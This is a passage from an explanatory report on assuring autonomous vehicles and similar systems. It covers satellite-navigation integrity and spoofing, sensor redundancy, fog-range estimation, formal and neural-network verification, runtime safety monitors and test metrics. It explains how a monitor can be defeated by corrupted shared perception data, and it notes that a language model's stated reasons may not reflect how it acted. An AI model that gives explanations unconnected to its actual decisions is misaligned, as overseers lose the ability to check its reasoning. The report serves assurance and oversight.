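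Engineers turn this definition into four quantities. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without a warning, and the time to alert is how quickly the warning must come once the error exceeds that limit. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. The receiver can't measure its true error in flight, so it calculates a protection level, which is a bound that the error should exceed no more often than the permitted integrity risk. The crew can use the system while the protection level is below the alert limit.

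For example, an LPV-200 approach uses satellite guidance to bring an aircraft down to about 200 feet (61 metres) above the runway, where the pilots must see the runway or climb away. According to *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers check their own signals, the alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, and the time to alert is 6 seconds. The integrity risk must be below 1 in 5 million per approach. The table shows some possible vertical errors during such an approach.

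| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 22 m | The crew continues, correctly |
| 2 m | 38 m | The system warns the crew, who break off a safe approach |
| 25 m | 22 m | The protection level is wrong, but the error is within the alert limit |
| 40 m | 22 m | The crew continues with a dangerous error and no warning |

The integrity requirement applies to the last row. The separate accuracy requirement is that 95% of vertical errors be below 4 metres. A receiver could meet the accuracy requirement and still be wrong by 100 metres once in a thousand approaches, which is 5,000 times as often as the integrity requirement allows.

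Receivers find faults by checking whether their measurements agree. In a simplified example from *Advanced RAIM*, two measurements of the same position have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If one reads 0 and the other 10, the best estimate is 5. But because both measurements contain errors, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2. A gap of 10 is about 7 times that, so at least one measurement is almost certainly faulty. A real receiver makes similar comparisons among many satellites, for instance by recalculating its position without the suspect satellites and checking how far the result moves.

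The designers again trade misses against false alarms when they decide how large a disagreement should trigger an alert. ICAO also limits the chance of an interruption from any cause to 8 in a million per 15 seconds.

The check can't detect a fault that shifts every measurement by the same amount. GLONASS, the Russian system, has twice had faults that affected several satellites at once. The protection level allows for such faults using an estimate of how often they happen, so it is only as reliable as that estimate.

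A spoofing attacker exploits this blind spot by transmitting counterfeit signals that agree with one another on a false position, so the receiver finds no inconsistency and calculates a small protection level around the wrong place. The one-in-5-million figure then no longer applies, because it accounts only for the rates of accidental faults. Jamming, which drowns out the real signals, is easier to detect because the receiver can no longer calculate its position and can warn the crew.

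Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* calls jamming and spoofing a significant concern of the last decade and discusses attacks on the correction messages that aircraft use to improve their position estimates. Civil aviation usually gets its integrity information from the services that send these messages, so an attacker might be able to counterfeit the warnings too. Instruments that don't use satellite signals, such as gyroscopes and pressure altimeters, can expose a crude attack, but a slow drift in the reported position is harder to catch.

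### Data problems in military systems

Military systems are likely to face false data, as well as every problem that affects civilian systems. Holland Michel (2021) studied such problems for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in *Known Unknowns*. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common ones as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use.

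Sensor data can be incomplete, low in quality, false, or unlike the data used to develop the system, and each problem calls for different evidence. If a hill hides part of the sky from an air-defence system watching for missiles, the system's data is incomplete, and a survey of its field of view will reveal the gap. If heavy rain weakens the radar signal, the data is of low quality, which engineers can measure. False data is harder to find because it can be complete and precise. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a robot scout that takes its location from a phone mast and marks the wrong street as safe because an enemy has tampered with the signal. Only an independent source could expose the error. Data unlike the development data may have none of the other three faults, so measuring the sensor won't reveal the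 problem.

Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems in war will inevitably fail in ways no one can anticipate, and he calls these failures "known unknowns". If a sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor at the time.

One objection is that engineers can catch a fault without foreseeing it. The receiver that reads 0 and 10 can detect that something is wrong, whatever the cause. This objection is strong when faults are accidental and independent sources are available. It is weaker in war, because an enemy will look for errors that the checks don't catch, and soldiers may not have time to consult another source.

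### When two sensors fail together

The usual defence against a faulty sensor is to add another. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But suppose 10% of each sensor's failures come from a common cause, such as a shared power supply. The common cause then disables both once in 10,000 uses, and independent failures add less than one in a million to that. Both sensors therefore fail together about once in 9,900 uses, which is about 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent.

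A third sensor with the same weakness barely helps, because a failure with a common cause disables all three. Halving the share of such failures would nearly halve the risk, so a different kind of sensor or a separate power supply is usually a better use of the money.

Two sensors can also fail together without sharing any parts. Suppose a camera and a lidar never fail in clear air, and each fails 10% of the time in fog, which is present 1% of the time. Each then fails once in 1,000 uses on average. Even if their failures within fog are independent, both fail in 1% of foggy uses, which is the rate that matters to a driver already in fog. Over all uses, both fail once in 10,000, while someone who simply multiplied the two averages would expect once in a million.

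Extra sensors also affect false alarms. If a car brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it has fewer false alarms but more misses. With three sensors, it can follow the majority, which reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor, as long as all three are fairly accurate and fail independently.

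Majority voting can do harm when one sensor is much better than the others. Suppose that in fog a radar is right 95% of the time, and a camera and a lidar are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 82% of the time, so the car would do better to follow the radar alone. Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, similarly found that majority voting didn't necessarily make vehicles more reliable when they shared reports about, say, a pedestrian at a junction. They propose ranking the vehicles by how well placed they are, for instance by distance and viewing angle, and having a vehicle change its conclusion only if all the better-placed vehicles it consults contradict it.

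### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the company's reliance on cameras by arguing that other sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose between them and may choose wrongly. Supporters of cameras add that people drive by sight and that road signs and markings are designed for it. Cameras are also cheap, and a car with one kind of sensor is simpler to build and test.

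The argument about conflicting sensors has some merit. Radar waves can bounce off several surfaces and produce "ghost" objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Some of these, such as a timing mismatch between a camera and a lidar, can't occur in a car with only one sensor. The voting example also shows that combining a good sensor badly with poor ones can give worse results than using the good one alone.

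However, that is a problem with how the software combines the data. If the software has accurate estimates of each sensor's reliability in the current conditions, an extra sensor can't increase the lowest expected loss it can achieve, because it can ignore readings that aren't useful. Software without such estimates can at least treat a disagreement between sensors as a sign that something is wrong, and slow the car down. A car with only cameras avoids conflicts between camera and radar data, but if all its cameras face the same fog, it has no other type of sensor to check them against.

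Critics also point out that camera images often deteriorate. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Camera & Weather Problem Is Serious*, Zachary Shahan, who has had a Tesla for more than six years, writes that low sun blinds its cameras and heavy rain makes their images basically useless. He has also had to find other ways to see behind him when parking because of water left on the car after rain. One owner's experience doesn't show how often the system fails, but his fits what Smith and colleagues found when drops settled on their camera's window.

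Human eyes also fail in fog, so the comparison with human drivers does little to support relying on cameras alone there. The evidence favours adding radar to any car that has to keep driving at a reasonable speed in such conditions. A camera-only car could still be as safe if it slowed down or stopped whenever its cameras became inadequate, though it would be less useful in bad weather. Its safety would then depend on detecting the problem in time, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's system does this.

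### Noticing that a sensor has stopped working well

Software has to detect that its view of the road is obscured before it can treat the hidden area as unknown rather than empty. It can check the sensor data for signs of this. Glare leaves patches of pixels at maximum brightness, dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, and fog reduces contrast, especially for distant objects. The software can also check whether the sensors detect things that should be there, such as lane markings recorded on the car's map.

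Some plausible signs of how well a sensor is working are unreliable. In the fog test by Smith and colleagues, the number of points lidar recorded on a target rose as visibility fell, perhaps because the target was wet. A car that used the number of points to judge its lidar could conclude that conditions were improving. Combining sensors can also hide a problem. Possenti and colleagues note that methods designed to keep working when one sensor deteriorates don't necessarily identify that sensor, so it may go unrepaired.

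In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) uses lidar reflections from fog to estimate how far the lidar can detect objects. Software first separates the points that come from fog from those that come from solid objects. Most systems discard the fog points, but Lee keeps those between 0.5 and 3 metres from the sensor and measures how quickly their brightness falls with distance. On a logarithmic scale, brightness falls in a roughly straight line. Half the line's slope gives the fog's density, and dividing a constant by the density gives the detection range. The system produces about 14 estimates a second.

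In six test runs through heavy fog, the estimates differed from the distance at which the lidar first detected an object by an average of 1.99 metres. That error was 58% lower than that of a baseline that used no measurements and presumably guessed the average distance each time. But the 1.99-metre figure comes from a statistical model that Lee fitted to the recordings, not from the formula alone. The formula's constant, 3.912, also seems to be a mistake. Lee says it corresponds to a contrast of 5%, but it corresponds to 2%, and the constant for 5% is about 3.0. With that constant, the range in two reference recordings would be about 14 metres instead of 17 to 19, and the safe speed would be about 6 km/h lower.

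The method also has limits at higher speeds. Its estimates stop at 60 metres, which is enough at 24 m/s (86 km/h), but a car at 30 m/s needs 90 metres. To reduce random jumps, the software takes the median of 11 successive measurements, five of which come after the moment being estimated. Waiting for those five takes more than a third of a second, during which a car at 22 m/s travels about 8 metres.

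As with braking, the designers have to choose a threshold for acting. Suppose the car is driving at 13 m/s, so it needs a range of 20 metres. Suppose also that the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, roughly what an average error of 1.99 metres implies.

| Car slows if the estimate is below | Fails to slow when the true range is 18 m | Slows needlessly when the true range is 24 m |
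|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 21% | 5% |
| 24 m | Under 1% | 50% |

Raising the threshold by 4 metres nearly eliminates cases where the system fails to notice that its sensors can't see far enough, but it makes the car slow down in half the cases where it has range to spare. The system makes about 50,000 estimates an hour, so if one in 10,000 produced a separate false alert, the driver would get five an hour and might start to ignore them.

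Designers can reduce this trade-off by adjusting the speed gradually to match the estimated range. A small error then changes the speed by only a few kilometres an hour, whereas a false alert that hands control to the driver interrupts the trip. The car still needs a safety margin, because an overestimate will let it drive too fast.

To set that margin as aviation does, a maker would treat the required detection range as the alert limit and calculate a range that the sensor almost certainly exceeds. That calculation depends on how often the estimate is wrong by 10 or 20 metres. The maker can't work that out from an average error of 2 metres, and six runs through fog are far too few to measure it.

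## Inspecting how the system processes its data

Knowing how far a car's sensors can detect objects in fog helps only if the software slows the car accordingly. Test drives can show whether it does so on particular days. Someone who can examine the software may be able to establish more, such as whether the car will slow down in every situation of a certain type. How much they can establish depends mainly on whether people wrote the software's rules or a neural network learned them from examples.

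### Checking software that people wrote

Suppose the car must slow down within one second if its estimated detection range falls below its stopping distance. In conventional software, an inspector can find the code that implements this requirement and the tests that exercise that code. Engineers call this traceability. An inspector can also trace code back to requirements, because code that doesn't match any requirement may do something nobody asked for.

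Reviewers also check code against general rules. For example, the coding standards for the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft, ban functions that call themselves and variables that don't immediately get a meaningful value (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017, *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Static analysers, programs that examine code without running it, find many common mistakes, but they have no information about what the programmer intended (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*). If a programmer typed "above" instead of "below" in the rule about slowing down, a static analyser would probably miss the mistake.

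Formal verification can catch software mistakes by comparing the software, or a model of it, with a precise statement of what it should do. In model checking, a program explores every state the modelled system can reach and, if one of them breaks a requirement, lists the steps that led there. In theorem proving, people construct a mathematical proof and a program checks it. Both methods cover cases that testers would not think of, but the results are reliable only if the model and the requirements are accurate.

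### Proving that a car keeps a safe distance

A safe following distance is one property that engineers can prove. Suppose one car follows another in the same lane, and the car in front brakes without warning. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives the minimum gap under a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety:

d = v × t + a × t² / 2 + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

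Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes time t to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than B, which is at least b. If d is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before stopping, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. In the worst case, the front car slows down at least as quickly as the rear one, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end. If it starts larger than d, it is still above zero at the end, so the cars never touch.

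For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car needs up to 95 metres to stop and the front car needs at least 56, so the minimum gap is 39 metres.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following these rules don't collide. They then translated the verified model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the same prover for a car on a single straight lane with another car ahead or behind. Their proof holds for a trip of any length, even if the car's reaction time and braking power vary within stated limits. When they checked two neural networks that had learned to drive in a simulator, they found many situations where the networks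 would act unsafely. They attribute these partly to inconsistencies between the simulator and the written specification.

### What the proof assumes about perception

The formula uses the true gap and the true speed of the car in front, but the software has only estimates of them. Suppose the front car is doing 20 m/s, but the software estimates 30. The minimum gap is 70 metres, but the software keeps only 39, so the cars could collide. If fog hides the front car completely, the software has nothing to put into the formula. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply in either case because it assumes correct perception.

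*Certified Control* (2021) criticizes several safety proofs for self-driving cars because they cover control but assume that perception is reliable. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers with formal guarantees and found that those about sensing and perception were often vague. An inspector who receives a proof should therefore ask for a list of its assumptions and evidence that each one holds on the road.

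A "perception contract" is one way to make the assumption explicit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes it as an assumed bound on a vision system's error that is tight enough for the safety proof to work. In the example, if the software overestimates the gap by at most 2 metres and the front car's speed by at most 2 m/s, keeping an estimated gap of 48 metres instead of 39 restores the guarantee.

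*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives the bound on perception error from measured errors and lets it vary with the system's state, since perception is often less accurate in some situations than in others. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines several kinds of evidence in an emergency-braking example with three distance sensors. The software uses the median of their readings, which is accurate whenever at least two of the three readings are. Guarantees from the makers of the radar and laser sensors cover the conditions those sensors are designed for, and simulations cover the rest, with a target confidence of 99.9%.

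These methods are progress because they replace an unstated assumption with a testable one. But a bound measured in clear air may not hold in fog, and a bound on the error in a lorry's position does not cover a lorry that the software does not detect.

### Why nobody can write a requirement for "pedestrian"

Proving that perception is correct would require a definition of correct perception. Engineers can write a formula for a following distance, but to define a pedestrian they would need a rule that takes millions of pixel values and determines whether a person is present. The rule would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and someone carrying a mattress, but exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Nobody knows how to write such a rule, which is why engineers train networks on labelled examples instead. *Certified Control* concludes that it isn't clear which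 properties of a perception system anyone would want to verify.

A trained network consists of a standard program and a large set of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The inspector can read all the parameters but cannot trace a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians in fog, to a particular group of them, because no group corresponds to that requirement. The audit catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) accordingly divides the measures auditors look for into those concerning the data, the AI component, the software around it and its operation.

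### Reviewing the training data

The training data is the closest thing a learned component has to a specification, and inspectors can check some of the data's properties by counting. Suppose a maker has a million labelled images. Fog appears in 5,000 of them, and 100 of those also show a stationary lorry. If the 100 images are successive frames from three drives, the network has effectively learned from three foggy encounters with stationary lorries. NHTSA has asked Tesla about its training data, but outsiders without a regulator's powers usually can't get these counts.

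The origin of the training data matters too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign network trained on German images. The network recognised 96% of German signs but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the tests used only types of sign that also exist in Germany. An inspector who knew where the images came from could have predicted that the network would do worse on foreign signs, but not by how much.

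Inspectors can also estimate how many labels are wrong by having experts relabel a sample. If the experts relabel 1,000 random images and find 20 errors, the error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. But if only 0.5% of the images show fog, the sample will contain about five foggy images, which is too few to reliably estimate the error rate in fog. Inspectors should sample foggy images separately.

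Labelling errors are likely to be more common in images with poor visibility, because annotators can't label a lorry they can't see. The network may then learn to treat a faint grey shape as empty road. If the same annotators labelled the test images, missing the lorry will also be scored as correct. Annotators can avoid these errors by checking radar data or a clear image of the same scene.

Even training data with good coverage doesn't ensure that a network learned what it should. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained sixteen small steering networks on simulated images of a city road in clear air, fog, darkness and low sun. None passed a strict driving test in the simulator, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. A data review can therefore reveal gaps that make a failure likely, but it can't show that a network works.

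### What neural-network verification can prove

Nobody can define a pedestrian in general, but verification tools can check whether any small change to a given image, within a stated limit, would change a network's answer. They calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce, working towards the output.

Suppose a pixel's brightness x is between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit of a tiny network calculates 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so its value is between 0 and 0.2. If the network's output is 1 minus three times the unit's value, the output must be between 0.4 and 1. A car that brakes whenever the output is above 0.3 will therefore brake for every brightness in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody tested.

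The calculated range can be wider than the true one. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 0.2, subtracting one from the other always gives 0. A method that tracks only each unit's range would calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network is unsafe. Tools narrow the ranges by splitting the problem into smaller pieces, which takes time and memory.

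Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The table shows some of the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues reported for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. "Disproved" means that the tool found an input that broke the required property.

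| Network | Parameters | Permitted change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 proved, 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 of full brightness | 123 proved out of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 proved, 6 disproved, out of 100 |
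| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel, by 1 to 15 brightness levels | None proved, 36 disproved, out of 45 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 proved out of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool succeeded on the largest network but performed poorly on transformers about 2,000 times smaller, partly because transformers contain more complicated operations. The winner also proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector, but the detector's images were only 52 pixels wide. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) tried two methods on larger image-labelling networks. Both ran out of memory, so the paper estimated probabilities instead of proving bounds.

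Some networks are trained to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly classified 57% of a standard set of small photographs. For only 35% of the photographs could the tool prove that the network's answer would stay correct under changes of up to 8/255.

The tools can also be wrong. The winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner solved 123. But that test would rarely expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

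The main limitation for driving is the type of change. Fog alters most pixels by far more than the 1/255 limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it would also permit countless images that no camera could produce. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) instead verified a network of about 657,000 parameters against changes in brightness and contrast, and against people and vehicles appearing in images of an airport.

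Ghalan and colleagues similarly rendered each view of a simulated road twice, in clear air and in fog, and blended the two images in every proportion from 0% to 100% fog. A verification tool then calculated how far a neural network's steering could drift across the whole range. The four networks they tested were small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 units. On a highway, the tool's verdicts agreed with simulated drives in all six cases with fog, darkness or low sun, although the researchers had used drives on that road to set one constant in their safety limit.

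The results for a city road are harder to interpret. A network trained only in clear air had a steering error of 0.69 times the limit in full fog, but 1.01 times the limit in a 41% blend. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that testing only full fog would have missed the failure. But the network left its lane every time it drove in full fog, even though its calculated error there was within the limit, so the calculation must have missed something about the drive. A blend of two images may also differ from real light fog, which hides distant objects much more than near ones.

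### Putting a simple monitor around a complex component

If a component is too complex to verify, engineers can add a simpler program, called a monitor, that checks its commands before the system acts on them. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car that chooses its own speed and must not reach a certain point. If the car is p metres from that point and its software runs at least once every T seconds, it can safely approach at any speed below p/T until the next check. With 10 metres left and half a second between checks, the monitor would allow any speed below 20 m/s. An inspector can verify this rule completely, even if the network proposing the speed has a billion parameters.

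When the network proposes an unsafe action, the monitor can override it with a safe one, such as braking. If the network ranks several actions, the monitor can choose the highest-ranked safe one. Before the car is on the road, engineers can also check whether the network would ever break the monitor's safety rule.

Sifakis and Harel recommend combining learned components with conventional ones, and describe a trend towards checking systems while they run rather than proving them correct in advance. Runtime checking suits driving because nobody can list every situation a car will meet. It also lets inspectors concentrate on a small program.

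However, the monitor needs an accurate value of p. Suppose the car is 5 metres from an obstacle, but fog has distorted the lidar data and the software estimates 10 metres. The monitor will allow the car to approach at 15 m/s, and the car will hit the obstacle before the next check. The Simplex architecture is a well-known version of this design in which a verified controller takes over in dangerous situations. *Certified Control* notes that Simplex does not address flaws in perception.

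When a monitor relies on the same data as the network it checks, errors in that data can cause most of the remaining risk. Suppose that in every million decisions, the network makes 10 dangerous choices from good data and 5 because the data doesn't show an obstacle. A monitor that catches 99% of the first group and none of the second reduces the total from 15 to 5.1. A monitor with its own radar could catch some of the remaining errors if the radar doesn't fail in the same conditions, but it would also raise more false alarms.

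### End-to-end models and stated reasons

An end-to-end driving model uses a single network to turn camera images directly into driving commands such as steering. Its supporters argue that training everything together avoids the errors that build up when separate components pass results to one another, but this design may leave an inspector with no intermediate result to examine. A conventional system's log can show that the software labelled a shape as a lorry and then failed to brake, while a pure end-to-end model's log shows only the image and the command. Sifakis and Harel consider the lack of explanations a key barrier to using such models in critical systems, and write that no rigorous methods exist for validating them.

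Some end-to-end models produce intermediate results, such as a map of nearby vehicles. These results are useful evidence if the model's commands depend on them. If the network can also steer using information that bypasses the map, a correct map doesn't show that the steering is sound.

Other models produce explanations in words, such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing". The explanation is another output of the network and may not describe how the network chose its action. Language models are known to have this problem. For example, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can affect a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

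Inspectors can test a model's stated reason for an action by changing the thing it mentions. Suppose a model brakes in 100 scenes and outputs "a pedestrian is crossing" as its reason each time. If it still brakes in 40 of them after someone edits out the pedestrian, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for braking in those 40. The model may have had another good reason to brake, such as a red light, or it may have reacted to traces of the editing, so the inspector has to look at each case. Inspectors can also change the written reason before the model chooses an action. If the model brakes just the same when the text is changed to "the road is clear", the text probably has little influence on the action.

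A system's stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't reflect the computation, because it can be checked against other evidence. If the stated reason is that the road is clear but the radar detects a lorry, the car should slow down. But a convincing explanation shouldn't count as evidence of sound processing until it has passed checks like this one.

### What the safety standards require

Four standards are especially relevant to self-driving cars. The table gives the editions that Ghalan and colleagues cited in September 2026.

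| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | A broken cable cuts off the camera |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned | A working camera can't see through fog |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training data contains too little fog |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Safety of an autonomous product as a whole | The maker's safety argument leaves out fog |

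ISO 26262 requires makers to identify what could go wrong if a component fails, rate the risk and follow stricter processes for riskier components. This works well for brakes and wiring, but it doesn't cover a car that hits a lorry in fog while every part works as designed. ISO 21448 therefore requires makers to look for conditions in which the intended design performs badly and to reduce the resulting risk. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the work to AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 requires an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use.

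None of the four standards sets a minimum detection range in fog or a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. The maker chooses these figures and has to justify them, but the standards don't require it to publish its evidence. A buyer who learns that a car complies therefore still doesn't know how far away it can detect objects. Ghalan and colleagues add that the standards assume engineers can list the ways a component might fail, which is hardest to do for the end-to-end models that perform best.

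### Certifying a machine as if it were a driver

Fisher and colleagues propose certifying autonomous systems using a framework that divides a system's behaviour into three layers. The reactions layer contains rapid adjustments, such as keeping a car in its lane. The rules layer contains explicit rules, such as speed limits. The principles layer covers unusual situations in which the system may have to break a rule, for instance by crossing to the wrong side of the road to avoid an obstacle.

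The division into layers helps inspectors choose methods. Theorem proving has worked for control systems in the reactions layer, and model checking suits explicit rules. In the principles layer, inspectors need to know why the system acted. A car that speeds because it misread a sign needs a different correction from one that speeds to avoid a collision, even if both reach the same speed.

Regulators would have to state their requirements much more precisely than they do for people, specifying which rules the system must obey, what it must never do and how much work it must complete. Without a minimum amount of work, an air-traffic system could keep aircraft apart by grounding them all, and a car could avoid collisions by staying parked.

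Fisher and colleagues suggest finding these requirements by starting with how authorities license people for the same job. Some tests need to change, since software could store the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. Inspectors also have to test abilities that examiners take for granted in people. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, but software might not unless its designers had planned for it. Few driving examiners test learners in fog, because they assume that people who can't see the road will slow down, but a regulator can't assume this of an autonomous car.

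The framework's main weakness is that it works best for systems whose designers kept the three layers separate, and an end-to-end network may mix them. Even carefully verified rules can produce the wrong action if perception describes the road incorrectly.

### Whether trust requires understanding

Lyons and colleagues argue that people need to understand an autonomous system's goals, limitations and methods of analysis in order to trust it appropriately. Certifiers especially need this understanding, because they have to argue that the system will always behave as intended and can't test every combination of failures. Lyons and colleagues also recommend training users with the system in a variety of situations, since they don't think transparency is enough by itself.

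People already rely on many things they don't understand. Fisher and colleagues point out that few people know how cloud storage works, or how pressing a car's brake pedal affects its speed. But drivers are relying on engineers who understand brakes and inspectors who have checked them. There may be nobody who understands a large neural network well enough for its users to rely on them in the same way.

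Trusting something without understanding how it works can be reasonable when it resembles earlier cases. Doctors used general anaesthetics successfully for generations without knowing how they worked, because they had seen the results in many patients and new patients resembled earlier ones. Driving examiners can't inspect a learner's brain, but a new driver shares an instinct for self-preservation with other drivers. Similarity is less certain for a neural network, because it may not fail in the ways that people do and an update can change it overnight.

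The reply is therefore convincing when plenty of evidence comes from the same version of the system in the same conditions. A car that has driven safely through a city for years doesn't become dangerous because nobody can explain its network. Understanding the network matters more when conditions change, because past results don't show whether it relied on something that fog will hide. It also matters after an update. An inspector can read the changes to conventional code, but retraining may have altered every parameter in a network.

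Users need much less understanding than certifiers do. A driver needs to know that the network may not detect a lorry in fog, and whether the car will then slow down by itself or rely on her to do it, but she doesn't need to know how the network represents a lorry.

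## Testing accuracy and confidence scores under controlled conditions

Testers can measure how often a network misses lorries in fog without understanding how it represents them. They mainly use recorded data, simulations and test tracks.

| Setting | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded test set | The sensor data and the movements of everyone else on the road | The effects of the car's own actions |
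| Simulation | The road, weather and traffic that the tester specifies | Anything the simulator models badly |
| Test track | The route and the positions of the obstacles, with a real car and real sensors | Most kinds of traffic, and weather that testers can't produce |

A recorded test set is sensor data that people have labelled with the right answers. Every version of the software receives the same data, so any difference between two scores comes from the software. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the software does. If the software brakes, the recorded vehicle behind carries on as it did on the day and may pass straight through the car. In simulation and on a track, the car's actions affect what happens next. Engineers call this closed-loop testing.

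A driving system that scores better on recorded data can drive worse in simulation. *iPad* (2025), which describes a driving model, compares 20 saved versions of the model on recorded data and in simulation. Versions with better collision scores on the recordings tended to drive worse in the simulation, perhaps because the recorded traffic couldn't react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods. It reports no reliable relationship between how closely a method's planned path matched a human driver's recorded path and how well the method drove in simulation. A score that also included collisions and progress predicted driving in simulation much better, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), though some methods still ranked differently in simulation.

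### Accuracy in each condition

Suppose software is tested on 10,000 images, 100 of which show fog, and gets 9,900 of them right, an accuracy of 99%. If 70 of its 100 mistakes are in clear air and 30 are in fog, its accuracy is 99.3% in clear air and only 70% in fog. It is wrong more than 40 times as often in fog, but the overall figure hides this because only 1% of the images show fog. Even if the software failed on every foggy image, its overall accuracy would still be 98.3%. In a valley where half of all driving is in fog, the software that scored 99% would be right only about 85% of the time.

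Testers should report accuracy separately for each condition, and they need enough images of each. With 100 foggy images, a measured accuracy of 70% is consistent with a true accuracy from about 61% to 79%. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to about 67% to 73%, but it stays wider if many of the images are successive frames from the same drive.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. It scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are real. The best detector, YOLO11m, scored 0.68 in clear daytime conditions, 0.52 in rain, 0.52 in snow and 0.32 at night. All five lost at least half their score at night.

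YOLO11m scored 0.69 in fog, slightly higher than in clear air, but this doesn't show that fog is harmless. The clear images came from a different dataset than the others, so differences in scenes and cameras may also have affected the scores. All five detectors did at least as well on buses in fog as in clear air, but fog is very unlikely to be the reason, and the foggy images contained only 23 buses. A fairer test would use the same roads and vehicles with and without fog.

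### Whether detection scores predict collisions

Standard detection scores treat every miss alike. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs a detector as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an obstacle moving at a steady speed, or not at all, rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the required deceleration:

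a = w² / (2 × (R − w × t))

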